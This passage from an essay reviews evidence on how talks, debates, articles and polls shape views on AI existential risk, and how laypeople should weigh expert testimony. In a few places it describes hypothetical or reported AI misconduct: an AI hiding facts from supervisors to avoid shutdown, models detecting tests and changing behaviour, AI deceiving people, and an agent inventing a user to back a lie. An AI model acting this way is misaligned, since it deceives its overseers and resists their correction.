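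Respondents may have rated Gates's lecture highly partly out of politeness. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, and respondents had corresponded with Gates, who had not yet paid them. Gates replied that they seemed quite happy to criticise. The lecture also came after two and a half hours of other material, which could have made it easier to follow or more tedious.

### Authority or content

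If respondents had gone mainly by credentials, Russell and Christiano should have beaten Gates easily, but they came fifth and sixth overall.

The ratings are weak evidence that an author's profession matters. The three authors who were not AI researchers came second, seventh and eighth out of eight, so their places add up to 17. If profession made no difference, three authors picked at random would have a total that high or higher about one time in five (11 of 56 possible combinations).

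The intended audience explains the order better. Gates and Burns note that Christiano's, Cotra's and Carlsmith's items are popular with effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the research on AI safety. Those three items took the bottom three places, which would happen by chance once in 56 times. However, Gates and Burns grouped the items this way in their commentary on the results, and it is easy to find a pattern in eight items after seeing the order.

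Gates had some authority too. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates guessed that the conversations had gone well partly because of friendliness, a decent knowledge of AI, and "status markers", namely a post at Stanford and some earlier AI work at Berkeley. The lecture was associated with the university and reported the opinions of the audience's own colleagues. Its success shows that a speaker who is not an AI researcher can be well received by people who say they want to hear from AI researchers, though a stranger without such connections might have done worse with the same slides.

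### What 97 researchers said

The interviews behind the lecture took place in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 researchers, 92 of them picked at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The median age was about 30, and doctoral students were the largest group.

About 76 per cent had heard of AI safety. Forty-one per cent had heard of AI alignment, compared with the 39 per cent Gates first reported from 86 of the interviews.

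To explain the problem, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates then asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point.

Next, Gates supposed that this AI needs human approval for its plans and notices that the plans fail when people shut it down. It might therefore leave inconvenient facts out of the one-page memo it gives its supervisors. Of 91 researchers, 55 accepted at some point that such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off, and that this is dangerous.

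These counts are generous because anyone who ever called an argument valid counted as accepting it. At least 18 of the 95 also called the alignment argument invalid at another point in the conversation. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic check.

Most of the common objections were predictions about what engineers would do. Some researchers expected ordinary progress in AI to solve the alignment problem, or testing to catch faults before release. Others said that nobody would design an objective that gave a machine a reason to resist shutdown, or that people and other AI systems would supervise it. Still others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Gates answered that most people have far less power than an advanced AI might, and that people resemble each other much more than they would resemble a machine.

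A speaker's fame does little to answer these objections. Someone who trusts testing needs a reason to think tests will fail, such as Christiano's point that models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. Other researchers accepted that AI was dangerous, but seventeen thought misuse by people was the bigger problem and eleven thought other large-scale risks were worse than AI. The interviews were under way when Russia invaded Ukraine.

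A researcher's field may also have affected their response. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, 30 per cent of researchers rejected the alignment argument, compared with 57 per cent in computer vision. People who work with rewards often see programs behave like the boat. But each group had only about 20 people, and Gates, in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, calls the comparisons between fields chaotic.

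In the same analysis, researchers who accepted both arguments had higher average h-indices, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (correlation 0.37, p = 0.002). That correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only one calculated, but the team calculated a great many. The results show no sign that more distinguished researchers were harder to convince.

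The researchers interviewed may have been readier than most to agree with an interviewer. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors replied, and described those who did as friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work, to help or to earn the fee. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it should not have especially attracted researchers who were worried about it.

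Selection can be much stronger at a public lecture. When Gates asked the live audience at Stanford the same questions, nearly everyone who typed an answer accepted both arguments. They had chosen to come, and had just listened to 23 minutes of the case for both arguments.

### Effects five months later

Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five to six months afterwards, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them, or 51 per cent, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve said it had led them to do something new in their work, but none had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

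People who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become more concerned, because the question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved. Some may have decided that the case for concern was weaker than they had thought. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the rest. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed, so some of the reported effects may have come from the rapid changes in AI during those months.

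Even so, a public talk would probably have less effect than these interviews, in which researchers could object and get an answer. Gates came to think that changing established researchers' minds takes a real dialogue, because their views are more settled.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, wrote in 2022 about discussing AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. He counted short chats, talks and questions at a poster. The academics were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they were less likely to take him seriously if he began with human extinction. He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its answers.

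He also did better when he explained why some people worry about AI risk than when he tried to persuade anyone. His listeners rarely changed their research even when they agreed with him, and some were more interested in describing their existing work as safety research.

The order in which a speaker presents the case for AI risk may matter more than whether the speaker mentions extinction. Gates's lecture openly argues that AI could cause human extinction, and its success seems to conflict with Hobbhahn's advice on the subject. But Gates spent several minutes on recent systems and a survey of researchers before raising extinction, and invited viewers to judge the reasoning for themselves.

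Hobbhahn found that Cotra's detailed account of how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well in conversation, yet respondents ranked her essay seventh of eight. In person, he could choose the parts that suited his listener and clear up misunderstandings. He was also a machine learning researcher talking to his peers, so his success could be due to either the conversation format or his being a fellow researcher.

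The few professors Hobbhahn talked to were the most dismissive. He suggested that this was because they had a stake in their current research, had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing, and greatly outranked him. The last reason would be a direct effect of source credibility, but he talked to too few professors to confirm it. He also found that the conversations had become easier over the years, but could not tell whether this was because his explanations had improved, people trusted a doctoral student more, or AI had become more impressive.

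### Liking and persuasion

Neither the ratings nor Hobbhahn's account measures how much anyone's beliefs changed. Someone could like and agree with all four of Steinhardt's posts and still consider extinction absurd, because only part of the last post deals with AI risk. Carlsmith's lecture, which ranked last, is about existential risk throughout. The ratings may therefore partly reflect how much each author asked people to accept, so Gates's second place is better evidence about talks on AI risk than Steinhardt's first place.

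Severin Field did try to measure changes of belief among experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He gave each of them one of four readings at random:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- *Situational Awareness*, a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
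- a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline

Before and after reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They found Russell's essay the most convincing of the four, but none of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. Their complaints were similar to those Gates and Burns heard. One respondent objected to "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

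Field's experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more between two readings, and few short essays are likely to change experts' views that much.

Russell placed first here and fifth in the earlier study, but the results don't conflict because he had different competition in each. Field's experiment also doesn't show whether Russell's standing helped him, because his name appeared only on his own essay.

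### Swapping the names

When Gates and Burns published their ratings, a reader suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay, for example, would appear under the name of a well-known machine learning researcher. Gates agreed that status seemed important but thought they would probably lack the money, time and access to researchers.

An invented example shows why the existing ratings can't settle the question. Suppose that researchers would give these average scores:

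| Name on the text | Technical text | Philosophical text |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Philosopher | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Here the AI researcher's name adds 0.4 points and the technical text adds 0.8. But if the AI researcher writes only the technical text and the philosopher only the philosophical one, a study will have only two ratings, 5.6 for the AI researcher's text and 4.4 for the philosopher's. The 1.2-point gap would be the same if the name added all 1.2 points and the text added none. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to test all four combinations of name and text, with readers assigned to them at random.

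To test the effect of an author's name, it would be better to have an AI researcher and a philosopher write two new texts together, both endorsing every word, and to show each reader only one of their names. That attribution would be incomplete but true, while false names would be dishonest. Using new texts would also avoid the risk that readers might recognise a well-known essay. To test talks, both authors could record both scripts. Comparing the recordings with the printed versions would help to separate the effect of a speaker's name from the effect of good delivery.

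The experimenter should ask about beliefs before the reading, straight after it and some months later, and should give another group something unrelated to read. Otherwise the study would again measure how much people liked the text, or the experimenter would mistake the effect of new AI systems for the effect of the text.

The standard errors in the Gates and Burns study imply that individual ratings of liking vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. An experiment would need about 120 readers for each name, or 240 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points. Recruiting them would take about 4,800 invitations at Gates's response rate of 5 per cent, or 1,600 at the 15 per cent that AI Impacts achieved in 2023. Testing whether a famous name helps a philosophical text more than a technical one, by 0.4 points, would take about four times as many readers.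 That is nearly 1,000 people, which is still fewer than AI Impacts surveyed in 2023.

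## Opinion measured before and after talks, debates and videos

Several organisations have asked members of the public the same questions about AI risk before and after a talk, debate, video or article. These studies measure changes of mind directly, whereas Gates and Burns measured only how researchers rated the material. A single speaker or news item typically raised people's estimates of the danger immediately by a few percentage points. Opinion moved the other way in the one debate between equally eminent scientists, and in a small test that printed objections under each argument.

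### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections that colleagues had suggested. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that audience members answered anonymously on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

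About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
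| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The average is a better guide to the size of the effect than the median given in the paper's abstract. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which looks like a much bigger change but only means that the middle answer moved from the 40–60 range to the next one up.

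If people had changed their answers at random, a split as lopsided as 29 to 6 would almost never occur. Something that evening moved them, but the study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to Soares's arguments. Some of it may be a demand effect, where people give the answer they think the researchers want. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the study with the moderator. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please them but don't remove it. Asking the same questions of a second audience that had heard Soares talk about something else would have given a rough measure of the demand effect.

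Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they were unimpressed and left early. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Progress in AI since those surveys may explain part of the gap, but self-selection probably explains much of it, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. The talk might have had more effect on people who were undecided, or less if they cared less about the issue.

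Kestin and Soares call the result for the experts noteworthy but tentative. They suggest that experts could better appreciate Kestin's objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be good at interpreting human goals. That is possible, but only two experts changed their estimates. Even if a quarter of all such experts would raise their estimates after an evening like this, about one in 18 groups of ten would include nobody who did (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

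"Expert" also had an unusual meaning here, because people were describing how much they had heard or read about arguments for existential risk, not how much they knew about AI. A full-time campaigner could have ticked "expert level", and a distinguished machine learning researcher who had never looked into those arguments should have ticked "a little".

### The Munk Debate

Unlike a talk, a debate gives both sides equal time. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held one in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews recorded before the debate in which all four set out their arguments.

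Bengio mainly argued that once machines smarter than people were easy to obtain, somebody would almost certainly give them disastrous instructions, on purpose or by mistake. He also argued that instrumental convergence could lead a machine to control or deceive the people around it. He didn't know whether machines that smart were three years away or thirty, but he wanted work to start at once, since decades of warnings had produced little action on climate change.

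Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, or a person might use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. The third route, which he thought people discussed too little, was competition. Companies that keep human managers would lose to companies that don't, and armies and governments would face the same pressure. People would end up without control and no longer needed, even if nobody had meant any harm or given a machine the wrong objective.

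LeCun compared AI to the turbojet. Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, because nobody had built one, yet engineers later made them so reliable that people fly without worrying. He expected AI to develop the same way, with engineers starting with systems much less intelligent than people, running them in a closed environment where they could switch them off, and improving them gradually. He also argued that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species and not from intelligence, since orangutans have no such wish. He said engineers wouldn't build a system if they found they couldn't make it safe.

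The argument about dominance misses Bengio's point, because a machine can need control to achieve some other goal without enjoying it. The turbojet argument is better. If early failures are small enough to survive, it answers Yudkowsky's claim that nobody will be able to learn from the first serious one. The weakest part of LeCun's case is his confidence that people would stop in time. Tegmark had already argued that companies ignored the precautions researchers used to recommend, connecting powerful systems to the internet and teaching them to write code because it was profitable.

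LeCun also conceded that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if somebody scaled them up to human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried, because he thought they lacked essential components, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. Three and a half years later, the leading companies still build their most capable systems on language models. Anyone who agrees with LeCun that this technology is unsafe therefore has more reason to worry now than his audience had then.

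Mitchell thought the danger was mostly hype. Current systems had no desires or agency, she said, and people project a mind onto anything that talks to them. Her example was a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had prompted the model throughout and typed everything in. This was a fair correction in 2023, but it would be harder to dismiss the agent Christiano described in Toronto three years later, which invented a user to support its own lie.

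Mitchell also argued that society has many layers of institutions and technology that protect it against sudden shocks. She accepted that AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but didn't think any of this came close to an existential threat. The only existential threat she found at all plausible was deliberate misuse, and she doubted AI would give people a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity.

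### The vote in Toronto

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Some 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

The size of the swing is doubtful. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. One viewer reported final support of 61 per cent instead of 64. The number of people who replied does not seem to be public. If it was 300, chance alone could easily have moved the result by five points in either direction.

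Even a perfect count would have favoured the side that started behind. If the arguments were equally good and one person in ten on each side switched, the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3. Support would fall from 67 to 63.6 per cent, which is almost exactly the official result.

The same example, in which 10 per cent of the audience switched, shows that a small swing doesn't mean that few people were persuaded. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was the net change, after people moving in opposite directions had cancelled out. To find out how many people changed their opinions, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

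### When eminent scientists disagree

LeCun and Bengio had shared the Turing Award for the same line of work, so the Toronto audience couldn't choose between them by asking who knew more about neural networks. People had to rely on the arguments, on how the speakers came across and on what they already believed. They could also see that the two scientists disagreed, whereas a TED audience hears only one and may assume that most of the speaker's colleagues agree.

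Viewers disagreed about which side argued better. In an online discussion, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one person thought that Bengio and Tegmark had drawn on years of alignment research and that their opponents had far weaker arguments. Another replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. This viewer credited Bengio with a few good ones but accused Tegmark of straw men and appeals to authority, and regretted that the organisers had invited him.

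The opponents had an advantage unrelated to their standing, because a listener had to accept only one of their arguments to vote against the motion. LeCun thought human-level AI was achievable and trusted engineers to make it safe, while Mitchell saw no evidence that anything so capable was coming, a position somewhat at odds with his. Bengio and Tegmark had to persuade listeners both that such machines might arrive and that engineers might fail to control them.

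The wording of the motion also made the vote harder to interpret. LeCun called safety a hard engineering problem, which is close to what Stuart Russell has said for years. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous unless engineers solve that problem, and who expects them to solve it, could reasonably vote either way on whether AI "poses an existential threat".

Disagreement is more awkward when one speaker is far more famous. At Toronto Tech Week in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics the year before, debated his former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, Frosst joked that it is "very difficult to come on stage and disagree with a Nobel laureate". Frosst still disagreed with Hinton about whether language models are conscious, but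 others in his position might soften their objections, and the audience would then hear a weaker case than the one the speaker believes.

### Written arguments with and without objections

Testing arguments in writing removes the effect of a debater's charm. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a 2024 AI Impacts poll of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a new estimate.

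In the first of four polls, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. One argument was that people will build highly competent systems with goals incompatible with human welfare, and that these systems will end up in charge. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the reply that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. If the text had no effect, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 80.

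AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. A split of 100 to 75 would happen by chance about one time in fifteen, so the evidence that these arguments persuaded anyone is weak. The evidence that the counterarguments mattered is stronger, although AI Impacts compared separate polls and did not randomly assign people to the two versions.

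Soares's audience also heard objections, yet their estimates rose. One likely reason is that he answered each objection, whereas the first poll presented objections without replies. A commenter on the AI Impacts results suggested printing a reply below each counterargument to see whether the effect would reverse again or disappear, but nobody appears to have tried it.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced, like the others, as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, yet people found it the third most compelling, ahead of most of the real arguments. Members of the public who call an argument for AI risk compelling may therefore be saying very little about its content. One person rated a real argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from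 26 per cent to zero.

### Famous names and trusted outlets

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of such risks, has tested news items and videos. In the first study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) recruited 500 people online and showed each of ten items to 50 of them. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised awareness more than articles did.

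Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction, before and after they watched or read an item. She counted the item as successful with anyone who added AI to the list or moved it higher, on average 40 per cent of people, and counted anyone who moved AI down as unaffected. This rule makes random changes look like successes. If AI Impacts had used it for the estimates in its main poll, it would have reported that its arguments worked on 20 per cent of people and ignored the 15 per cent who became less worried. The average estimates don't have this flaw, but they are open to demand effects because the study had no control group.

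A CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking was one of the most effective items. A commenter on a summary of the study suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Another doubted it, because a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had "unremarkable effects" compared with the other items. About three quarters of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whom the second commenter thought an excellent speaker. One item was a video and the other an article, so comparing them doesn't show whether Hawking's name helped. But the results don't support the idea that a famous scientist is enough to make a warning persuasive.

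In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study with seven items and 350 Americans. Items from more widely trusted outlets tended to move AI up the list of extinction events for more people. After an article in The Economist, 52 per cent of readers moved AI up the list, compared with around 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. In the relevant groups, more than 80 per cent expressed some trust in The Economist and fewer than two thirds in Fox News. However, the average estimate rose by roughly 8 points after the Fox News video, about as much as after The Economist article.

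Two articles from Time allow a more interesting comparison, because readers presumably trusted the magazine equally in both cases. One, by Yudkowsky, who has no degree, raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. The other, by Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science, and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, raised it by about 4 points, one of the smallest increases. With 50 readers for each article, the gap is imprecise, and the texts differed in much more than their authors' credentials.

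AI Impacts had tested the appeal to authority more directly. One of its eleven arguments was that experts take the risk seriously, and it did worst at raising estimates. This may be because the text said that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while the people polled had started with an average estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. As a commenter pointed out, readers who trusted the experts would have had a reason to lower their estimates.

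### Randomised tests and willingness to act

Random assignment solves much of the problem of missing control groups. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to see headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits. Since the groups differed only by chance beforehand, later differences between them were probably due to the headlines.

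*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, summarises the experiments as showing that headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against one version of Booch's and Luccioni's objection that worry about superintelligence is a distraction. The review notes that such warnings could still divert funding, expertise or the attention of regulators, which an experiment on individual readers can't detect. Headlines are also much shorter than talks, so the experiments don't show how large an effect Bostrom's or Russell's talks had.

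People can become more worried without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They were looking for messages that would create public demand for regulation, so a talk could fail their test and still change what its audience believes.

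### How long the changes last

Kestin and Soares repeated their questions as soon as the event ended, and the Observatory did so right after people finished reading or watching. Neither asked again later. Georgiadis cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that held for the Harvard audience, the 6.4-point rise would shrink to about three points.

A later survey would also need a control group, because public opinion is changing anyway. Otto Barten reports that 7 per cent of Americans in the Observatory's online samples listed AI among their top three extinction risks in December 2022, before they had seen any of its material. The share rose to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent a year later and 24 per cent in the latest survey. He considers the method rough, because some people plainly don't take the questions seriously, but thinks the upward trend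 is real.

### From the public to machine learning researchers

None of these studies sampled machine learning researchers, and there is reason to expect them to react differently. Soares had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Researchers who follow the debate can supply their own objections, so they may respond to any talk as people did to the arguments in the first AI Impacts poll, which were printed with counterarguments. They also have colleagues who will question a new opinion, and many have careers that depend on building AI.

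But experts in machine learning do not always know the arguments about risk. Some of those in Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, would count as newcomers on the Harvard scale of familiarity, like the people whose opinions Soares's talk changed most. If the Harvard pattern applied to them, a good talk could have a large effect, though Field's small trial of four readings did not detect one.

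Longer exposure to the arguments does not always bring informed people closer together either. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to discuss the arguments and look for events before 2030 that would change their minds, as it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven concerned participants, all experts in AI or related risks, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The other eleven, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave it 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far towards the other.

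## Whether a speaker's standing is a good reason to believe

Most people who watched Russell's 2017 TED talk could not have checked the theorem he mentioned, so they had to decide how far to trust him. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence:

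- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials and what other experts think of them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman defines experts as people who know many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard, nobody can yet say which speakers are experts on superintelligence, because the main questions about it are still open. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and how leading people in the field interpret it. Bostrom and Russell easily qualify in that sense.

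### Arguments on a stage

Outsiders can check some of an expert's statements but not others. Anyone can see that a robot has to stay switched on to fetch coffee, but only specialists can judge whether the usual training methods would produce a robot that tries to stay on for that reason. Goldman suggests that listeners who can't judge the evidence watch how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more.

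A TED audience can't apply this test, since the speaker has no opponent, and it works badly even in a debate. Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that well-prepared debaters will look better than genuine experts who debate poorly. Both sides of the climate dispute, for example, have people with smooth answers. Goldman also warns that polish can mislead. Harris speaks to the public for a living, so his fluency is weak evidence that he knows more than a laboratory scientist who speaks haltingly.

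### Counting the experts who agree

A long list of famous names can add surprisingly little. Suppose a speaker is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. The endorsement should then double a listener's odds, so someone who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) should move to 18 per cent (2 to 9). If a second speaker, Y, agrees with the first, X, the odds should be multiplied again by

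P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim false)

If Y is as good a judge as X and reached the view separately, this ratio is also 2, and the listener should move to 31 per cent. If Y believes whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and the listener should stay at 18 per cent. Goldman points out that Y's agreement still adds no evidence if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, provided Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong.

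The early warnings about AI overlapped a good deal and were far from independent, though the people who gave them were not blind followers. Bostrom's scale of intelligence, running from a mouse to Edward Witten, had already appeared in Yudkowsky's essay. Harris borrowed from Good and Russell, and Khatchadourian describes Hawking as echoing Bostrom's book.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings add more evidence. In Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement counts when that expert has examined the first expert's reasons and might have rejected them. Both men knew the argument for years without changing their work, and Hinton then found his own reason for concern in how digital copies of a model share what they learn. However, the same few language models impressed both men, so their errors could be related too.

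Levy objects that judging independence takes expertise. Scientists rely on one another constantly, and the right amount of reliance varies from field to field. Two outsiders could look at the same pattern of citations among alignment researchers and disagree about whether it shows a healthy field or a clique.

Eminent scientists also disagree, as LeCun and Bengio did in the Munk Debate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes LeCun's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as effectively zero, while Hinton put it at 20 per cent in 2025. A listener who trusts them equally, and treats their estimates as answers to the same question, might take the average, 10 per cent. That is still a very large risk, so disagreement among experts is a poor reason to relax. But averaging gives the most influence to whoever takes the most extreme position. If Hinton were replaced with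 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99 per cent, the average would rise to about 50. Listeners who can't tell which expert is better have little reason to adopt any particular figure.

### Which field the question belongs to

Credentials are evidence that established experts in a subject have examined someone and approved, so they work poorly for a new subject. Bostrom described his subject as "the philosophy of technological prediction", and by Khatchadourian's account his doctoral advisers respected him but rarely agreed with him. He later founded and directed an institute at Oxford. His post there showed that a university and a donor took him seriously, but no established body of experts on superintelligence existed to examine him. Hinton's Turing Award is a much stronger credential, but the judges gave it for work on neural networks and did not assess his forecasts.

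In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2018) warns about "epistemic trespassers", experts who confidently judge questions outside their competence. One example is the chemist Linus Pauling, a winner of two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claims and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud.

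Pauling's critics could at least run trials, but nobody can run one on a machine that doesn't exist. The question of whether people will lose control of AI also belongs to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" and gives the extinction of the dinosaurs as an example, since geologists, climatologists and others all hold part of the evidence. Each speaker could judge part of the case for AI risk better than the rest:

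| Speaker | What his background helps him judge | What it covers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, a philosopher | Whether the conclusions follow; whether intelligence must bring good aims | How trained systems behave |
| Harris, trained in neuroscience | Whether thought needs anything beyond physics | What machines will aim at, and when |
| Russell, a textbook author | How a stated objective goes wrong | Politics and the behaviour of companies |
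| Sutskever, a laboratory founder | How fast current methods are improving | Whether rivals will cooperate |

Sutskever was the best placed of the four to know what the next systems could do. But the most original claim in his TED talk, that competing companies would cooperate on safety, concerns economics and politics.

Sceptics can also be accused of speaking outside their expertise. Andrew Ng knew a great deal about neural networks in 2015, but that did not make him an authority on the next few hundred years. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared early safety work to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His comparison is an objection to confident safety proposals, but it does not support confident reassurance, because if nobody knows enough about future machines to make them safe, nobody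 can promise that they will be. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already in use, so engineers can develop safety measures alongside it. That reply has become stronger as AI has improved.

Trespassers sometimes defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. Ballantyne cites a 1941 experiment in which Cincinnati schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, because the same principle applied at the new depth. Harris's point that brains are physical systems carries over to computers in the same way, but he could not use what he learned from studying brains to work out what a machine trained by engineers will want.

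Ballantyne's advice is to learn the other field or claim less. Max Tegmark did the first when he moved his research from physics to machine learning. Bostrom partly did the second, since he argued about what would follow *if* superintelligence arrived and relied on a poll of AI experts for the date. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, but only for people who know when to defer and to whom. Bostrom does well by this standard, but Harris does worse because he treated AI researchers' reassurances mainly as a further reason for alarm.

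### Interests on both sides

Money can distort expert opinion a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Sceptics make a similar complaint about AI companies, whose leaders can attract investors by describing their products as powerful enough to be dangerous. This is a good reason to discount vague warnings from these leaders, but a request that could lose the company money is better evidence than a dramatic description. To use invented numbers, suppose a company's chief scientist would call its AI powerful and somewhat dangerous with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. Hearing this should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by only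 1.5. Suppose the same scientist would ask the company to stop training larger models with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. Hearing that request should multiply the odds by 10.

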